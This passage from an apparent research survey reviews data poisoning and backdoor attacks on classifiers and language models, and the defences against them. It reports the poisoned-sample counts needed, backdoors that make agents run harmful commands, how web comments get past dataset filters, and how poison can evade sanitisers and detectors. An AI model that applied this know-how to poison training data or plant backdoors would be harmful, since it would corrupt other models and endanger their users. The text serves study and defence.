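where $e$ depends on the success rate the attacker wants. The less the clean points vary in the trigger's direction, the larger $T$ becomes and the weaker the trigger can be. (The paper describes $T$ the other way round, as large where the data vary a lot, but the formula gives the opposite.) With no variation at all, even a very weak trigger would do at any share, which matches the assumption in the gradient count that clean data never touch the trigger.

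Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, also found that triggers work best in directions where clean data vary little. Their main result concerns an attacker who can use a stronger trigger in the training data than at test time. For linear classifiers with squared loss, the weight that the classifier learns for the trigger is roughly

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

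where $A$ and $C$ are nearly proportional to the poison share. This rises to a peak at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison behaved in a similar way. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the reason is that a very strong trigger makes the poisoned samples easy to classify. The loss on them is then close to zero, and so is their gradient.

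This qualifies the gradient count, because the terms from the $k$ poisoned samples shrink as the model learns them. Doubling the number of samples therefore may not double the effect. In the formula, the share matters more when the trigger is weak, because $h$ is then close to $A\alpha/B$, which is proportional to the share. When the trigger is strong, $h$ is close to $A/(C\alpha)$, and the share nearly cancels out.

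*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reaches a similar division in another way, using a model in which each training sample affects one randomly chosen coordinate out of $P$. If the numbers of samples and coordinates grow together, a small poison share leaves most coordinates untouched, and a few receive a single poisoned sample. If there are many samples per coordinate, each coordinate receives a mixture of clean and poisoned data, and chance differences average out. What a coordinate learns should then depend on the poison share, as on the line. But the theory assumes that poison is spread at random, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor aims every poisoned sample at the same association.

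None of the three theories derives a constant number of poisoned samples for a real language model. Together they suggest that the number needed is roughly constant while clean data contain little evidence about the trigger, and that the poisoned share of the data matters more as that evidence grows.

### Which samples the attacker uses

Later experiments tested the number of poisoned examples needed for more complicated behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out a hidden harmful action when a trigger was present. Across 161 runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They considered the backdoor installed if it worked on at least 90% of inputs with the trigger.

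No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples. The share of poison did not predict which runs would succeed. This supports the view that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but the number needed was higher than 250, and the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Chance also played a large part near the threshold. Four runs with identical data and almost identical training loss had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

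The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. In most successful runs with more poisoned than clean examples, the model also carried out the harmful action without the trigger.

An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples it uses, not only on how many. Muhamed and colleagues kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and found that the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they chose. They trained a second model to predict how well a set of examples would work, then checked the most promising sets by fine-tuning on them. The table compares the average random set with the best set they found, for three backdoors in small-scale tests.

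| Backdoor | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Average random set | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 4 | 200 | 4% | 78% |
| Giving a harmful command | 5 | 100 | 39% | 91% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 2 | 100 | 28% | 74% |

Combining the examples that worked best individually did not produce the best set. For the first backdoor, four copies of the most effective single example had no effect, because the examples in a set have to complement one another.

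This attacker can fine-tune the model thousands of times to compare sets of documents, which someone who posts text on the web cannot do. Still, Souly and colleagues measured how many documents of one kind were enough, and an attacker who chose better documents might need fewer. The failure of their attack with 100 documents therefore doesn't show that 100 are always harmless.

### Behaviour that has to survive later training

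*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent, a model that acts on a user's computer, run a harmful command. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then turned the models into agents through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on computer tasks, all with clean data. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one attempt produced the harmful command.

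When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs in normal use, the attack succeeded 13.1% of the time on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the success rate on the largest model was only 10.5%. Poison that stated the association as a fact in ordinary prose worked much better than poison that imitated conversations: 92.7% against 3.2% on the largest model with the normal-text trigger. Models without poison never produced the command.

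The attack became much weaker with less poison. In a single series of runs on the largest model with the rare trigger, the success rate was 20.0% at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The slight rise is probably chance. The success rate on a single attempt would have been even lower. The lowest share still meant 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed to make models produce gibberish.

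Those 2,500 documents were short, however, with about 500,000 tokens in all, not much more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. The agent attack therefore seems to need ten times as much poison when measured in documents, but about the same amount when measured in tokens. Either way, an amount that reliably produced gibberish hardly worked for a harmful action that had to survive further training. Nobody tried the more effective trigger with so little poison, and every model trained on the same amount of data, so these results can't show whether the agent attack depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents.

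### Poison on its way into a dataset

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 how much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of pretraining text. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

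Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a pretraining dataset. They replaced existing comments with poison in stored copies of web pages, then processed the copies with the tools used to prepare Dolma 3.

| Stage | Estimated share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of 181,857 pages |
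| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page then survives filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |

Multiplied together, these give 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 web pages. Advertisements did not work at all, because their content is missing from the plain text that crawlers extract.

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match that total, which would take more than six million attempts at the 0.13% survival rate. That rate counts every page without a comment section as a failed attempt. Among pages that have one, about 4% of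 comments would survive.

Other parts of the estimate may be too high. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, so they did not measure how many comments real sites would block as spam. All their pages were already in the archive, so the estimate also leaves out the chance that a crawler does not return after the attacker posts. Commercial developers may use different crawlers and stricter filters.

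Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of false claims. Rewriting would therefore stop the gibberish attack, which has the best evidence that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough.

### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on clean text mixed with comments that favoured one company over a competitor. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice. With 0.001% poison, this rate rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

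Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on more data, and the same poisoned share meant more poison in total. Readers can therefore compare runs with similar amounts of poison but very different shares.

| Parameters | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | about 280,000 | 11.1 points |
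| 65 million | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The amount of poison predicts the effect much better than its share does. This adds useful evidence because the attack has no trigger and changes answers to ordinary questions. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, model size varied along with the data, so the same doubt applies. The clean text probably contained little about most of the comparisons tested, such as whether one carmaker is better than another on rough roads, so it may have done little to counteract the poison. The poison in each run also came from only 40 short texts, repeated many times, so a developer who removes duplicates might catch it.

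Clean instruction tuning removed most of the effect. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.1% poison raised the preference by 19.0 points, of which 2.6 remained after tuning. Smaller models kept more of the bias, whereas in the agent experiments larger models were more likely to keep the harmful behaviour.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people now want to damage models by poisoning their training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026. It asks website owners to include hidden links to poisoned data so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Its website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says the project aims to damage such systems. One of the people involved told *The Register*, a technology news site, that members work for large US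 AI companies and that the poison is computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

Landymore notes that it is unclear how many sites will take part and whether companies can easily filter out the data. No one seems to have measured an effect on any model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make commercial chatbots useless by corrupting their training data, and warns of a high risk of collateral damage.

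The 250-document result gives these campaigns little support. Souly and colleagues taught a model one response to a trigger that hardly occurs elsewhere, while Poison Fountain is an indiscriminate attack that aims to make models worse at programming in general. Every correct program in the training data counteracts it. In image classifiers, such attacks needed at least a constant share of the data, and sometimes a growing one. If the same holds for code, the project would have to supply a noticeable fraction of all the code a developer collects, and more code as datasets grow.

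## Finding and limiting poisoned data, 2017 to 2026

Nobody can read a whole web-scale dataset, so a developer who wants to remove poison needs a rule to separate it from clean data. Most rules assume something about the poison, such as that it lies far from ordinary samples or that a network learns it unusually quickly. An attacker who knows the rule can design poison that breaks the assumption. A defence tested only against standard attacks may therefore be weaker than its results suggest.

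### A ceiling on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much harm any attacker could do to an SVM whose owner first removes outliers. They combined two filters. If $\mu_y$ is the centre of class $y$ and $\mu_{-y}$ the centre of the other class, a training point $x$ with label $y$ stays only if

$$\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert \le r_y \quad\text{and}\quad \big|(x-\mu_y)\cdot(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\big| \le s_y$$

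The first condition limits how far a point can lie from its class centre in any direction. The second limits that distance along the line between the two class centres, where a poisoned point can most easily pass for the other class.

Let $F$ be the set of points that pass both filters, $n$ the number of clean points and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned points divided by $n$. For any model $\theta$, the loss on clean data and poison together is at most

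$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta;x,y) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The second term is the worst case, in which all the poisoned data is at the permitted point with the highest loss. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's loss can't exceed $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$. The lowest value of $U$ is therefore an upper bound on the loss that any attack can cause.

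Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and at most 0.1 on any point that passes the filters. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the ceiling is 0.08. If the filters let through a point with a loss of 2, the ceiling for the same model rises to 0.65.

To find the lowest upper bound on the loss an attacker could cause, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly looked for the worst permitted data point and adjusted the model to it. Those points also form an attack. On two image datasets, the loss from this attack almost reached the bound, so the bound was not overly pessimistic there.

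The table shows the error after this attack. Poison percentages are relative to the clean data, so 30% means three poisoned points for every ten clean ones.

| Data | Class centres | Poison | Error without poison | Error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogs and fish | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Film reviews | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
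| Dogs and fish | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

With the true centres, the error was guaranteed not to exceed 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. The film reviews were much easier to attack. They contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is positive. The two classes also lie close together, and a filter that allows for the ordinary variation in wording has to accept a wide range of poisoned data too.

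A real owner doesn't know the true centres and has to estimate them from data that may contain poison. In the example of the classifier on a line, when the filter removed anything labelled A beyond 4, nine poisoned points could move the boundary only to 6. If the owner calculates the centre of class A from all 18 points and removes anything more than 4 away from it, the attacker can place the nine poisoned points at 8. This pulls the centre to 4, so every point passes the filter and the boundary moves to 7. With little poison the centre hardly moves, and the digits stayed safe with up to 5% poison even when the owner estimated the centres.

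The ceiling holds even against attackers who know the defence, but only for models with a convex loss. It also assumes that the test data resemble the training data and that the filters remove few useful clean points. Calculating it requires clean data, so designers can use it to compare filters but not to certify a dataset that someone has already poisoned.

### Poison inside the filter's limits

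A year later, the same three researchers built attacks against filters that an owner could use in practice. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested the two filters above and three others. One removed samples with a high loss, much like the detector Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. Another removed samples far from their five nearest neighbours, and the third removed samples that did not fit the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter discarded 5% of each class, and the owner had to fit it to data that already contained the poison.

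To get past the neighbour filter, the attackers put many poisoned samples at the same point, making them each other's nearest neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct points are enough for the strongest attack on a two-class SVM, so grouping the samples this way does not weaken that attack. They searched for the most harmful points within the limits on distance.

The loss filter was harder to evade because poison that changes a model usually has a high loss under the original one. Koh and colleagues first chose a bad model as a decoy, then required the poison to have a low loss under that model. If the attack works, the victim's model ends up close to the decoy and fits the poison well, so the filter doesn't flag it. With the loss filter in place, this step raised the error on the Enron spam dataset from 10.0% to 23.7%.

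With 3% poison, their attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews, whichever of the five filters the owner used. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the filters. One of the new attacks took 27 seconds to raise the Enron error to 17%, compared with 286 minutes for an attack based on influence functions. On the digits 1 and 7, 3% poison barely raised the error, as the ceiling from 2017 had predicted.

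Koh and colleagues warn that regularisation, which keeps a model's parameters small, can backfire as a defence. Although it limits the influence of each sample, it also makes the model less able to fit a few odd samples without changing its other answers.

These experiments used linear models and an attacker who knew the clean data, the test data and the training method. The loss filter hindered the attack more when the attacker guessed the victim's loss function or training algorithm wrongly. Even so, the results show that poisoned samples can each look normal to an automatic filter and together do serious harm.

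### Traces in the features

A backdoor image with a small trigger hardly differs from other images in its pixels, but a network that has learned the trigger may represent it very differently. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find the poison:

1. The owner trains a network on all the data and records the output of a late layer for each image, its feature vector $R(x_i)$.
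2. For each class, the owner subtracts the average feature vector $\bar R$ from every feature vector.
3. The owner finds the direction $v$, of length one, in which these differences spread the most. This is the top singular vector.
4. Each image gets the score $\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. The owner removes the images with the highest scores from every class and trains a new network from scratch.

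The owner has to guess the largest possible number of poisoned images and removes one and a half times that many from each class.

The direction $v$ is useful because a poisoned class consists of two groups. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and the centres of the two groups differ by $\Delta$, the covariance of the class is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

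The last term adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along the line between the centres. If 10% of the class is poisoned and the centres lie ten standard deviations apart, the term adds 9 to the ordinary variance of 1. The direction of greatest spread then points from the clean images to the poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a trigger to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each of which has 5,000 clean images. In the worst case for their filter among the main results, it missed 57 of 250 airplanes labelled "bird", but retraining still reduced the backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. In most other cases, the filter missed ten or fewer poisoned images. An owner who expects 500 poisoned images discards 750 images from each class, and so loses at least 7,000 clean images in all, but accuracy stayed at about 92 to 93%.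 The filter failed when the researchers applied it directly to the pixels.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also examined features class by class. They compressed the outputs of the last hidden layer into fewer numbers, then split each class into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres. In their experiments, poisoned and clean samples almost always ended up in different clusters.

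K-means produces two clusters even if a class is clean, so the owner still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests. A clean class usually splits into halves of similar size, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious. A high silhouette score, which means the clusters are clearly separated, is also suspicious. The third test, which takes the most computation, trains a new network without one cluster and then uses the network to classify the samples in that cluster. If it classifies most of the samples labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably mislabelled stop signs with a trigger.

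### When the traces disappear

Both methods depend on a clear gap between poisoned and clean features, and some attacks leave hardly any. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that appear correctly labeled and do not visibly contain the trigger. The researchers gave the spectral method the poisoned class and had it flag 135 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images.

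According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean features can also be hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images. Tran and colleagues had some success against such triggers, so the result may depend on the network and the amount of poison. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing backdoor samples. These backdoors came from weaknesses in unpoisoned networks, so this test differed from looking for an attacker's training samples.

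Poison adds variance roughly in proportion to its share of a class. If it makes up 0.1% of the class, a gap of ten standard deviations between poisoned and clean images adds only a tenth of the clean data's variance, and ordinary differences between images dominate. The gap would have to exceed about 32 standard deviations before the poison's direction had the greatest spread. K-means has a similar limit, because splitting a bell-shaped cloud in half removes about 64% of its variance along one direction, and the poison has to add more than that before k-means separates it. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of samples, the poison would therefore become harder to detect as the class grows, unless the network also represents the trigger more strongly.

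The original experiments do not show how well either method works against an attacker who tries to evade it. Tran and colleagues tested ordinary mislabelled poison, and Chen and colleagues' image experiments followed the poisoning procedure from *BadNets*, which is not designed to hide the poison's features.

### Searching for the trigger

A customer who receives a finished network may have no training data to inspect. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, searched for the trigger in the network itself. For each class $t$, they looked for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that make the network $f$ assign clean images to that class:

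$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. The second term penalises large masks. Making the network classify any image as a "7" normally requires changing much of the image, but a small patch in a corner may be enough if the network has a backdoor for that class. The owner therefore looks for a class whose mask is much smaller than those of the other classes.

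This search assumes that one small pattern works on every image. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture breaks this assumption because it needs a large mask. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* describes triggers that work only on images from one class, which also break the assumption and are harder to detect. Nguyen and Tran designed their image-specific triggers to break it too. Normally trained networks can also have patterns that act like triggers, so a small mask does not prove an attack.

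The owner needs the network and some clean images, and must repeat the search for every class. That is easy for ten classes but takes much longer for a face-recognition system with thousands of people.

### Samples that the network learns first

Several recent defences stop the backdoor from forming by separating poisoned data from clean data during training. They rely on the observation that networks learn to recognise a trigger sooner than they learn most ordinary images. But some clean images are also easy to learn, so removing every sample with a low loss would discard useful data.

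Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, deliberately made the backdoor stronger in order to find its source. Their method, HARVEY, first trains a network normally and takes the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains most of the poison. It then trains a new reference network on that half and makes it unlearn the other half. The reference network gets better at recognising poison, which gives a better split, and the process repeats. The loss they use for splitting is

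$$L = C\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the sample's label and $C$ is a constant. They set the threshold at $C/2$, so a sample counts as poison if the reference network gives its label a probability above one half.

The final reference network also gives a high probability to many clean images of the attacker's chosen class. HARVEY recovers these images with an early version of the reference network, which still distinguishes them from poison, and then trains the final network on the cleaned data. Across six attacks and several datasets and network designs, the attacks' success rate stayed below 2%, with little loss of accuracy. Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than some backdoors need. Zhao and Wressnegger separately tested an attack adapted to HARVEY.

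Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, no longer tried to recover all the clean data. They kept only a coreset, a smaller selection of samples that still teaches the network the main task. The selection depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the network is about an image:

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x)$$

With ten classes, an image has an entropy of about 0.08 if the network gives one class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, and 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two classes. The entropy of poisoned images usually drops early in training, while that of many clean images stays high for longer.

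Towards the end of training the network is confident about almost everything, so selecting samples by their entropy then can let many poisoned samples through. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore average the entropy over many passes through the data. They also make the network partly unlearn the uncertain samples after each pass, which widens the gap in entropy between those samples and the rest. They report that the method stopped every backdoor they tested, with accuracy close to that of a network trained on clean data and a similar total training time, because the final network trains on fewer images.

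This approach doesn't require a class of images known to be clean or a guess about the trigger's shape. It would still fail if the network learned the poison no faster than ordinary data, as happens in some attacks on contrastive learning.

### Guarantees by voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) introduced a defense that works whatever the poison looks like. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote among their predictions. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based only on its content, so adding one sample doesn't move any of the others.

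Suppose 100 models vote on an image, with 60 for class A and 40 for class B. One poisoned sample reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote. If it turns a vote for A into a vote for B, the result becomes 59 to 41. After nine poisoned samples it is at worst 51 to 49, and A still wins. Ten could produce a tie. In general, A is safe from $r$ poisoned samples if

$$n_A - r > n_B + r$$

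where $n_A$ is its number of votes and $n_B$ is the number for the runner-up. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole method, because the attacker's knowledge doesn't let one sample affect two models.

The guarantee applies to each answer separately, so an image that divides the models 51 to 49 gets no protection. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models guarantees safety from only 49 poisoned samples. Tolerating more poisoned samples requires more models, which leaves each model less data to learn from. The table shows the minimum number of models needed to rule out some of the attacks described earlier, assuming that every model gives the same answer on clean data.

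| Attack | Poisoned samples | Models needed | Clean data per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled backdoor on CIFAR-10 | 75 | 151 | about 330 images |
| Gibberish backdoor, 260 billion tokens | 250 | 501 | about 520 million tokens |
| Expired domains in LAION-400M | 40,000 | 80,001 | about 5,000 pictures |

Models each trained on 330 small photographs would be much less accurate than one trained on all 50,000, and they would often disagree, which weakens the guarantee further. At 20 tokens per parameter, 520 million tokens are enough for a language model with about 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion parameters for the model that used all the text. Guarding against the attack in the last row, which uses domains that cost $60, would require training tens of thousands of models.

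This defense scales differently depending on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of samples. If it needs a share, a larger dataset requires proportionally more models, and each part stays the same size. If 250 documents are always enough, the number of parts stays at 501 and each part grows with the dataset. A dataset of 20 trillion tokens would give each part about 40 billion, enough to train a model with 2 billion parameters. Such a model would be far more usable, but the owner would still have to run all 501 for every answer.

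Voting also can't protect against an attacker who alters every training image, because then every model learns from altered data. Adversarial training works better against that attack.

### What carries over to language models

Most of these methods compare samples that share a label. This still works when a language model acts as a classifier, and Chen and colleagues included a small test on film reviews. A chat model has no such labels. One could treat each next token as a label, but a single document would then have hundreds of labels, and the gibberish in a poisoned document would be spread over many of them.

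The small share of poison is another problem. In the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. If an owner treated all the text as one class, the formula for spectral signatures would require a gap of about 800 standard deviations between poisoned and clean text for the poison to produce the direction of greatest spread.

Searching for a trigger is also harder in a chat model. *Neural Cleanse* tries every class, but a chat model has too many possible answers to list. Voting works only if the models can produce exactly the same output. They could vote on one token at a time, but if 501 models each wrote a whole paragraph, the paragraphs would probably all be different.

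An auditor can look for poison by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) looked for poison that makes a model insert the attacker's chosen content whenever it does a particular task, such as writing verse. The attack needs no separate trigger, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the content. The auditor needs only the two models' outputs and next-token probabilities.

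Sun and colleagues began with 141 candidate tasks. For each one, they measured how differently the two models predicted the next token. If $p$ and $q$ are the models' probabilities and $m$ is the average of the two, the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$D = \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The difference is zero if the original and fine-tuned models make identical predictions. Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a large difference does not show that someone has poisoned the model. The method therefore takes the three tasks with the largest differences and samples answers from both models. It reports poison if new content appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and in none of the original model's.

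In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The attack succeeded in 53 of them, meaning the chosen content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the target task. The audit identified the right task for 45 of these 53 and for 56 of all 108. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

The audit was much less accurate when Sun and colleagues checked the answers for all 141 tasks instead of narrowing them down first. It flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 poisoned ones. The ranking became less reliable when the ordinary training data covered more of the candidate tasks. With 40 or 100 training tasks instead of 20, the audit named the right task for at most two of 12 poisoned models, down from eight. Checking the top ten tasks brought the number back to eight, but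 the answers took more than three times as much computation.

The audit can miss an attack if the original model already uses the attacker's chosen word, or if the poison names a different member of a category each time. The target task also has to be among the candidates. When the researchers removed it, the audit declared 100 of the 108 poisoned models clean. They also tested twelve models with attacks adapted to the audit. The cases it missed in the main test suggest an attacker could try varying the wording or using content that already appears in the original model's answers.

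The audit assumes that the original model is clean, so it can't reliably find poison from pretraining. If both models insert the same content, the comparison removes it from the list of suspicious strings. A developer would need a reference model trained on different data, but the two models would then also differ in many harmless ways.

Most evidence on limiting pretraining poison comes from steps that developers take for other reasons, such as rewriting web text and training on clean data afterward. Neither is reliable, because rewriting preserves most false claims and a thoroughly learned backdoor can survive safety training. An attacker who expects these steps could write plausible false statements and plant enough of them to withstand later training.
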